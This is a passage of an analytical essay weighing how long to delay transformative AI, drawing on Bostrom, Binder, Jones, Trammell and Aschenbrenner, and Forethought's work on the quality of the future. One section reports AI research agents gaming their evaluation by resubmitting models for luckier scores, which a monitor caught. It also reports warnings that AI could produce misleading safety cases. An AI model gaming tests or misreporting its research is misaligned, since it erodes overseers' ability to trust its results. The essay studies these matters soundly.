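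The result depends on treating humanity's date as typical and on being able to see grabby aliens if they exist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the visibility assumption, arguing that machines could spread without the galaxy-scale energy use that astronomers look for. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that rivals are far away. But they would have to be extraordinarily close to change the result. For a year's delay to lose even one part in a million, civilisations would have to start about 3 million light years apart, roughly the distance to the nearest large galaxy. At high speed they could cross that distance in a few million years, so we would also need to explain why none has already arrived in a universe 13.8 billion years old.

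The economist Wim Naudé recommends accelerating AI as a precaution, partly because of the "dark forest" hypothesis, on which civilisations hide and destroy any others they find. But if hostile aliens are equally likely to arrive in any of the next 200 million years, the chance that they arrive during a ten-year delay is only 1 in 20 million. To outweigh that risk, ten years of AI safety work would only have to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by slightly more than 1 in 20 million.

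Aliens also affect how much is at stake in our survival. A 2007 reply to Bostrom on the Bayesian Investor Blog accepted that his conclusion would fail if intelligent life already occupied most of the universe, but found no plausible argument that this was likely enough. Hanson's later model comes closer to providing such an argument. In *What Is At Stake?*, he concludes that an astronomical amount of value, though not all of it, still depends on us, and that what matters in the end is how we change the mix of civilisations.

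Suppose alien lives are worth as much as human ones. If humanity died out, neighbouring aliens would eventually settle our region of space, so the loss would mostly be the value missing during the hundreds of millions of years it was empty. Extinction would then amount to a very long delay, far less bad than Bostrom thought but still hundreds of millions of times worse than a delay of one year. Safety would still take priority over speed, although both would matter less relative to ordinary concerns on Earth.

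### If more resources do not mean proportionally more value

Bostrom's argument depends on at least a large part of value being *aggregative*, meaning that one person's welfare counts just as much no matter how many other happy people there are. Someone might reject this. If the variety of lives is part of what makes a future good, the billionth galaxy may add much less value than the first.

Diminishing returns make timing matter less. If value grows with the square root of resources, losing 2 parts in 10 billion of the galaxies loses only 1 part in 10 billion of the value. If value stops growing once humanity has filled the Milky Way, losing distant galaxies doesn't reduce it. Humanity would still have to survive to get any of the value. A delay would lose more value than the table implies only if returns increased, so that each galaxy added more than the last. Even if value rose with the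 square of resources, the loss would only double.

The same applies to the worry that people in the distant future will be poor and crowded, with lives barely worth living. That would make every galaxy less valuable, so it would reduce both the loss from delay and the benefit of survival. The conclusion would change only if future lives were bad overall, in which case neither speed nor survival would be worth pursuing for its own sake.

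### Pure time preference and a risk that never falls

Pure time preference raises the weight of timing more than anything considered so far. At 1% a year, the loss from a year's delay is about 50 million times the loss from delayed expansion alone. In the running example, waiting 175 years is justified if delayed expansion is the only loss counted, but adding a 1% discount cuts the wait to eight years. Even with the discount, a first year of delay that removes two percentage points of risk gains more than it loses.

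Bostrom says that his argument can accommodate some discounting, but only at a minute rate. At one part in a million a year, a benefit 30 billion years away has almost no weight, and half of the reachable galaxies take about that long to reach even at the speed of light. Someone who discounts at any familiar rate in effect ignores the cosmic future and compares speed and safety only over the next few centuries.

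There are strong reasons not to discount in this way. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports Ord's argument that steady discounting makes one death in 6,000 years matter more than a billion deaths in 9,000 years. Any rate above about 0.7% a year has this result. A rate that changes over time can avoid it, but leaves a person open to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Utilitarians usually reject discounting, but Bostrom adds that they may need some form of it for their sums to work if our actions could affect infinitely many people.

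Schwitzgebel accepts Ord's objections but thinks we can still care less about the far future. A parent can care intensely about their children, somewhat about their grandchildren, and only dimly about descendants sixty generations away. This is a preference for particular people and societies rather than for earlier dates. It makes timing matter more for the sake of those close to us, but it doesn't make a year's delay in reaching the galaxies any worse.

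He also doubts that there will be a cosmic future to delay, because technology keeps giving people new ways to destroy themselves. He expects the risk of extinction to stay at perhaps 1% a century or more, and at that rate the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10^44. A permanent risk works much like a discount rate, in this case about one part in 10,000 a year. This risk makes the loss from a year's delay roughly half a million times as large as expansion does, but raising the chance of survival by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would still make up for it.

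The best reply is that we can't be sure the risk will stay so high. Settlements in distant galaxies would be hard to destroy all at once, and the futures in which humanity spreads that far would contain nearly all the expected value even if they were unlikely. In the comments on his post, Schwitzgebel concedes that his objection may not be enough on its own. He then relies partly on the claim that we have no idea which present actions would help humanity survive for a million years. If he is right, this undermines the benefit side of the table, because a tiny threshold is no use to someone who can't tell whether a delay helps or harms.

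### Acting on tiny probabilities

Sums like Schwitzgebel's make many people distrust arguments about the far future. He multiplies ten billion lives by a hundred million years to get 10^18 lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth a billion lives. It seems wrong to base decisions on such remote possibilities, when they could justify almost any sacrifice in the present.

This is a serious objection to some uses of Bostrom's figures, but it has little effect on the choice between speed and safety. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that settling other galaxies is possible. The expected loss from delaying settlement and the expected value of surviving to attempt it both fall by a factor of a million, so their ratio stays the same. Both do shrink relative to benefits that are closer and more certain, such as curing a disease next year.

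Someone might instead ignore any *change* in probability smaller than, say, one in a million. That would rule out the gains in the table for delays of up to a thousand years, so a one-in-60-million improvement in survival could no longer justify waiting a century. This rule favours speed only when the safety gain is that small. A fall in transition risk from 20% to 18% is far above the threshold.

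The rule matters more to an individual than to a government. A single researcher or donor may change the chance of catastrophe by less than one in a million, and under the rule they would ignore that effect. But the same person is just as unlikely to bring transformative AI forward by a year, so the rule is no reason to work on speed instead.

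## Estimate what extra time does to the chance of survival

Extra time lets people make transformative AI safer before they deploy it, but it also exposes them for longer to dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, that a safe and very capable AI might have prevented. In the running example, the first year of waiting clearly raises the chance of survival. Waiting another year starts to lower that chance at some point before a century has passed, by which time almost no transition risk is left to remove.

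In 2021, Damon Binder found the turning point with a model that Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as minimalist. In the model, people can launch the AI in any year, and their only aim is for humanity to end up safe. Humanity is lost if the launch goes wrong, but otherwise the AI permanently removes the background risk.

### When to stop waiting

Let h be the background risk and r the rate of safety progress, both as continuous yearly rates. If the transition risk starts at p₀, then after t years of waiting it is p = p₀e^(−rt). The chance of lasting those t years is e^(−ht), so the overall chance of survival is

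S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

A little more waiting changes this in two ways. Safety work removes transition risk at the rate r × p. Meanwhile a background catastrophe may strike, at the rate h, but it makes a difference only in the share of cases, 1 − p, in which the launch would have gone well. Waiting therefore pays as long as r × p is greater than h × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = h/(h + r),

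and that is the moment to launch.

In the running example, h is 0.001 and r is about 0.105, the continuous equivalent of a 10% fall each year. Under the rule, launch should wait until the transition risk has fallen to 0.94%, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%.

| Years of waiting | Transition risk at launch | Chance of lasting until launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
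| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.94% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 175 | almost nothing | 83.9% | 83.9% |

The first ten years bring three quarters of the total gain. After that the curve is so flat that launching at any point between 20 and 40 years is at most about 0.6 percentage points worse than launching at the best date. In this example, there is therefore a strong reason to wait a decade but little reason to prefer 29 years to 22.

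The same formula covers the galaxies that move out of reach, because losing 2 parts in 10 billion of the future every year lowers its expected value exactly as a yearly risk of that size would. The 175-year wait calculated earlier would be best if this were the only loss from waiting, but the background risk is five million times larger. A civilisation that waited 175 years would have an 84% chance of survival, hardly better than if it had launched at once, and waiting more than 223 years would be worse than launching at once. Adding the lost galaxies to the background risk brings the best launch date forward by only about one minute, so in practice the background risk limits how long to wait and the lost galaxies can be ignored.

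### What moves the answer

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 51 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 29 years | 96.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 84.4% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 7 years | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 17 years | 97.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 years | 93.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% or less | none | 80.0% |

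A tenfold change in background risk moves the best launch date by about two decades. The best wait gets longer as safety progress slows, up to a point beyond which it is best to launch immediately. A few years are enough if the risk from AI halves every year, but if that risk barely falls, waiting only adds background risk. Bostrom finds the same pattern when he counts only the interests of people now alive. This pattern means two people can both favour an early launch while holding opposite views about how well safety research is going.

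The initial risk affects only how long the world takes to reach the threshold, not the stopping rule itself. Doubling that risk from 20% to 40% adds less than seven years.

Research rarely proceeds at a constant rate, so we should also consider cases where progress slows. If research can never remove 5 of the initial 20 percentage points of risk, while the other 15 shrink by a tenth each year, the best wait only falls from 29 years to 27, but the chance of survival falls to about 92%. If instead the first halving of the risk takes about nine and a half years and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before, the best wait rises to around 35 years, and the launch still carries a risk of over 4%. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the benefit of waiting, but they don't necessarily shorten the best wait. In all these cases, waiting another year is worthwhile if the work would remove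 more risk than the background adds, which is roughly a tenth of a percentage point in the example.

The model also assumes that safe AI would remove all of the background risk. Some might remain, for instance if governments kept threatening each other with nuclear weapons even when their AI systems advised against it. The remaining risk is no reason to launch sooner, because launching would not reduce it. If AI would remove only half of the background risk, the best wait in the example rises to about 36 years.

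Whoever makes the decision may also be considering a different background risk. A government that fears an enemy will destroy it might put the yearly danger to itself at 1%, even if the danger to humanity is 0.1%. Based on the danger to itself, it should launch after 8 years, when the transition risk is still 8.7%. Humanity's chance of survival would then be about 91% instead of 96%. A better safety technique might not make this government's launch any safer, since it could launch sooner at the same level of risk.

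*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends work that helps whenever transformative AI arrives, such as improving AI safety and governance and reducing all other existential risks. The table supports this, since cutting the background risk to a tenth raises the best attainable chance of survival by about three percentage points and makes a longer wait less risky.

### Whether growth itself makes the world safer

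If the background risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year forever, extinction is eventually certain under a permanent ban on transformative AI. Even a launch with a 90% chance of catastrophe would then be better than never launching. This conclusion assumes that only transformative AI can lower the background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the risk might fall without it.

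In the main model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of its possible consumption that a society keeps rather than gives up for safety. The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. When technology doubles, a society that consumes everything it can doubles its risk, but one that holds its consumption constant and puts the whole increase into safety halves x and so halves its risk.

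A poor society has little reason to give up consumption for safety, because people need the consumption and the future they would be protecting is not yet very good. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they pay for safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who discounts the future by 2% a year, technology that grows by 2% a year, and a risk today of 0.1%. On these assumptions, risk rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

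If technology could keep advancing along this path without transformative AI, a permanent ban on launching it would give a 65% chance of survival instead of none, so a launch would be worthwhile only if its risk could be brought below 35%. The risk in the running example starts below that level, but in a more pessimistic example it would not.

In the model, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would skip part of the dangerous period and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the running example, waiting ten years raises it by 12 points. The comparison is rough because the two models describe different dangers, but it suggests that the benefit of escaping the dangerous period sooner is small if doing so carries a large risk that research is quickly reducing.

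Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat risks of that kind separately, as dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. The effect of speed on the total risk then depends on how the yearly risk changes with speed. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts. If ζ is 1, the total risk is unchanged, just as taking longer over the same number of rounds of Russian roulette makes the game no safer. If ζ is 2, the total doubles. If it is 0.5, the total falls by about 30%.

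Good policy can strengthen the case for speed, because a society facing several dangerous experiments at once has more reason to pay for protection. This works best when one safety measure covers many experiments, as when monitoring wastewater gives early warning of any pandemic, and it doesn't work for equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on this sort of risk remains ambiguous even with ideal policy. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's qualification that the safest growth rate may have an upper limit if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

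The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that wealth will bring safety. According to *Summary*, a forum post on his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this objection, and it does make the risk depend directly on technology. But it still assumes a planner who spends the right amount on safety, which is a weakness. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal.

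In the running example, the launch becomes safer because researchers use the time before it. Neither version of the danger quite matches this, so neither is enough to decide whether to delay only AI.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

So far this section has treated survival as the only goal. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming much richer. He starts with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. In his model, society should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the multiple is already around six.

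How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, consumption has to rise 55-fold, so society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much instead of half, consumption has to rise only 57%, and society stops after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, society should never switch it on in either case.

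Jones's second model is closer to the running example, because the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Economists use a coefficient, γ, to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value, and γ is 1 for logarithmic utility.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
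| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%, because welfare has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, life today is worth 6 units a year and life with unlimited consumption is worth 7, so reaching that ceiling justifies at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would close much of the gap anyway, which halves the limit.

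The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Medical advances that halve the death rate give people more years of life, which is what extinction takes away, so they can offset a much larger risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the discount rate falls towards zero, which places more weight on the future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

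Jones's 29% limit is the fixed risk at which the benefits of using AI only just offset the danger, compared with never using it. Reaching the limit is therefore no reason to launch if the risk is still falling. A launch today at a risk of 20% is within this limit, but a launch ten years later would bring the same medical advances to almost all of the same later generations at a risk of 7%. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered further, and that his calculations apply after that. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, the results included some cases in which pausing was the best policy.

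Money can also speed up safety work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. The benefit depends on how effective the spending is. If it raised the yearly fall in transition risk from 10% to 20%, it would cut the best wait from 29 years to 17 and improve the chance of survival.

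### What is known about the two risks

The 0.1% background risk is weakly supported, because it is a modelling assumption that nobody derived from a record of past catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took it from the economist Nicholas Stern, who used it in 2007 to discount future welfare in his review of climate policy. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. If he is right, the best launch date is earlier than a constant risk implies.

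Expert judgement is the main alternative. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists in particular risks made forecasts alone, then spent months in teams trying to persuade each other. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 0.38%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and they leave out catastrophes that people survive.

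Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it implies a background risk of about 0.04% a year for the specialists and 0.008% for the superforecasters, both well below Stern's figure. If we put these into the stopping rule, with each group's AI forecast as the starting risk and the same 10% rate of progress, the best wait is about 20 years on the specialists' numbers and about 15 on the superforecasters'. The waits are close, despite an eightfold difference in AI risk, because the superforecasters' background risk is lower too. Waiting adds almost two percentage points to the chance of survival on the specialists' numbers, but less than a fifth of a point on the superforecasters'. Both waits are probably too short, because the forecasters presumably expected some safety work before launch, so their figures understate the risk of launching immediately.

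Other methods give higher figures for AI. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared the arrival of AGI with broad classes of earlier events and got probabilities between 5% and 60% that AI would take control of the resources humans now control, with averages of 16–26%. He thinks extinction is much less likely than loss of control, and that existential risk lies between the two. He calls the exercise rough, and it depends on his own choice of comparisons. The running example's 20% is within his range but far above the tournament's medians.

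An older post, *differential technological development some early thinking*, used a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. On a simple reading of their answers, bringing advanced AI forward could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the worst risks. Under Binder's rule, this is true only if a year of waiting removes less AI risk than the other dangers add. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI is getting safer, which none of these estimates measures.

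### Whether safety needs years or better systems

The 10% rate of safety progress rests on the assumption that progress depends on time alone. But researchers may learn little until they can study advanced systems and use them as assistants, as Bostrom assumes in his later models. If so, a year of delay before those systems exist lowers the transition risk much less than a year of delay afterwards.

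The best recent evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do safety research on their own. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small open-weight model out of each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again. The rules banned copying behaviour from a stronger model and any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

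On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

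The contest was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point this out and don't treat it as a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did, which may be a more informative result.

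In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full process. A model can therefore help to correct a slightly stronger one, at least where the faults are already known.

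All of this supports the view that access matters, because agents able to do this work are recent and compress weeks of trial and error into days. But the agents also relied on several years of human work. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Without the literature review, the agents closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score on that problem instead of 29%, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The agents also needed benchmarks to aim at, and when they trained against just one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. If people have to discover a failure and work out how to measure it before AI can fix it, a delay that gives them time to do so may be valuable even before the most advanced systems exist.

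The experiment doesn't give a value for r, because nobody knows how much closing a quarter of the gap on a flattery benchmark reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. The most dangerous failures may also be the hardest to work on this way. Some have no benchmark because they have never occurred. Others may appear only when an AI works by itself for days, so each test takes days too. Chen and colleagues expect that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Even if safety progress speeds up, the transition risk could rise if the systems become dangerous faster than safety improves.

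People might also fail to notice bad research. In the experiment, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to escape detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that research could go wrong even without cheating. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, so AI systems could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors spot, and produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous system.

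To see the effect of such a mistake in the running example, suppose again that 5 of the initial 20 percentage points never shrink, but that this time nobody knows, because every available test misses them. After 29 years people would launch on schedule, believing that the transition risk was 0.94% when it was really 5.7%. If nothing could reduce those 5 points, knowing about them would change the best date by only about two years. But if they could be reduced, people who believed the risk was already low would see no reason to try.

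## Estimate what extra time does to the quality of a surviving future

The survival model assigns the same value to every future in which humanity survives. But humanity could survive the arrival of transformative AI, last for a billion years and still waste most of what it could have achieved. An extra year of preparation matters if it makes that waste more or less likely, even if it doesn't change the chance of survival.

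*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the expected quality of the future given survival, and measures quality as a fraction of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Survival here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so a takeover by AI systems whose existence is worth nothing counts as a failure to survive, even if some people live through it.

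The paper belongs to *Better Futures*, a series that the research group Forethought published in August 2025. The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), uses an 80% chance of survival, as in the running example, and a quality of 10%. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views.

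If S is the chance of survival and F is the quality of the future if we survive, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F). The last two rows of the table are also his, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Chance of survival | Quality given survival | Gain from perfect quality, compared with gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | equal |
| 50% | 10% | 9 times |
| 80% | 50% | 4 times |
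| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can provide. For smaller steps, with survival at 80% and quality at 10%, one percentage point of quality is worth eight points of survival. Quality is therefore the better thing to work on if a point of it is less than eight times as hard to gain as a point of survival.

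A common error is to count survival as full success. Suppose a government imposes permanent mass surveillance, which raises the chance of survival from 80% to 95% but lowers quality from 10% to 8%. Survival becomes more likely, but the expected value falls from 8% to 7.6%. If quality is the same at every launch date, the error doesn't affect which date is best, because quality multiplies the value of every option equally. The best wait in the running example would still be 29 years.

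### Why a good future may be far from the best one

A future with a quality of 10% need not be miserable. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On their scale, a future is worth 10% of that if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible future.

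Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a "common-sense utopia" would pass that mark. In this future, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They think even this future could lose most of the achievable value through mistakes its inhabitants never notice.

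One such mistake would be to settle too little of the universe. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Another would be to mishandle digital minds. People might own them as software and leave them much worse off than they could have been, or give them the vote, after which the digital majority might discard whatever was distinctively valuable about human life. Societies could also act on a mistaken idea of wellbeing. Today, better health and less poverty are improvements whether wellbeing consists of pleasure or of friendship and knowledge. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would have to choose between these theories, because a world full of blissful minds with no friendships is close to ideal on the first and close to worthless on the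 second.

History offers some evidence that such errors are easy to make. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people still make such errors, and point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year.

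If one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future, it makes sense to multiply the factors that make a future good instead of adding them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and the best in a thousand reaches only 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about a fifteenth as much as the best in a thousand, even though each factor averages a half. This result depends on the factors multiplying and varying independently. If they were added instead, or if a society wise enough to get one right usually got the others right too, the average future would be much closer to the best.

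Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views make a mostly great future easy to reach, and find only one, which they consider implausible. If value rises in proportion to resources, humanity must use nearly all the resources it can reach, and in nearly the best way. They expect a few uses of resources to be far more valuable than the rest. Most views that put a ceiling on value are demanding too. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still rises almost in proportion to it. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a small amount of suffering can cancel much of the good. The exception is a view that puts a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution and counts good and bad together.

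The views on which great futures are rarest imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that the utopia already achieves much of what matters. If surviving futures are worth 50% on average, quality has only four times as much room for improvement as survival, instead of 36 times.

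A future can also score a low percentage without being bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the present, and that all its joy and freedom would be real.

### Whether people would find the best futures anyway

People who aim well can hit a small target. Engineers routinely build aeroplanes, even though few arrangements of metal can fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers two ways humanity might deliberately reach a great future.

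The first is that most people with power come to share the correct moral view and act on it. Present agreement on health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence for this, because those goods are useful for almost any goal. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

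Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which might remove much of today's disagreement. Forethought doubts that this would be enough. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange or demanding that people would learn them and carry on as before, or would avoid learning them. If there are none, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

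Great wealth might make people more generous, because another mansion matters less to someone who has many. The evidence for this is thin so far. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Wealthy people may also want things that never lose their appeal, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

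The second way, which Forethought finds more promising, is bargaining. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This could work even if the minority were tiny, provided it had something to trade.

Bargaining works less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. On moral views that weigh suffering heavily, carrying out a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Bargaining would also fail if so few people held power that none of them had the correct moral view.

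MacAskill once put the expected quality of a surviving future below 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments for optimism, then settled on 5–10%. These figures are judgements made without data, and each allows a very different ratio between quality and survival.

### Objections to the priority of quality

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) puts work on the quality of the future "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, rather than above it, because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve that quality. He says that if his argument fails, it will be on this point. He notes that AI safety and biosecurity also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts the comparison, asking whether that work has made anyone safer. The doubt is reasonable, since a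 field can grow and produce many papers without lowering the risk it studies.

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Seth Herd, who works full-time on AI alignment, says he thinks nobody who examines the arguments in detail can reasonably put the chance of disaster below 10%, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study the problem. Arepo replied that those who reject the pessimistic arguments have less reason to stay in the field or publicise their views. MacAskill's example already includes a 20% chance of disaster, and the case for quality would hold even if that chance were much higher. At a quality of 10%, survival has more room for improvement only if the chance of surviving is below 10%. If that chance is 50%, quality has nine times as much room.

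MacAskill also argues that quality is more neglected than survival, since nearly everyone wants to live and few people worry about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. He estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the risk would stay high only if people failed badly at pursuing their own interests. Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal, and that people spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone. David Mathers added that the failure can be collective. A company may keep doing something dangerous because it expects its rivals to continue even if it stops, so the danger can grow even when everyone wants to live. This convincingly explains how survival could remain neglected.

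Another dispute is about how good the future would be in a world that only just avoided catastrophe. MacAskill expects such a world to be badly coordinated, so its future would probably be worse than average. Larks, another commenter, objected that competition between companies and countries increases the danger from AI but has also produced much of human progress. MacAskill agrees that competition has driven progress, but thinks it may stop being useful once AI has made most of the discoveries that competition used to encourage.

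Survival might even be bad. JackM, commenting on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, gives two examples: wild animals might go on living mostly bad lives, or people might create huge numbers of suffering digital minds to do their work. MacAskill thinks the first matters little, because the sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, which digital minds could use but animals could not. The second is more serious. If the expected quality of a surviving future were below zero, making survival more likely would make things worse, and safety research would lose its impersonal justification.

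JackM concludes that improving the quality of the future is a safer bet than improving the odds of survival. This is true of quality in general, but particular policies meant to improve it are not safe bets. Ben West pointed out that giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but might also leave humans powerless among a far larger population of digital minds. People who all want a better future can therefore disagree about whether a given reform would improve it.

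### Whether waiting improves values

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then make choices it cannot undo. He and MacAskill call this period the "long reflection". MacAskill now calls a similar goal *viatopia*, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and major decisions are made through "thoughtful, reflective processes". He thinks we know so little about the best futures that committing to one today would be a great mistake.

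The long reflection is a reason to delay irreversible choices, but not necessarily to delay AI. If people could deploy transformative AI without locking in anyone's values or power, they could reflect afterwards, more safely and with better advice. Waiting improves the quality of the future only if deployment would stop improvements that would otherwise have continued.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one contributor argues for pausing now because early AI systems may shape what follows. During the pause, researchers could learn how to make AI better at moral reasoning, persuade companies to build systems that are uncertain about morality and want to do good, and find ways to make such systems safe. The first human-level AI might then challenge its users' values instead of flattering them. Another contributor agrees with these aims but would rather pause in about two years, when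 the same pause might achieve ten times as much because AI could help with the work.

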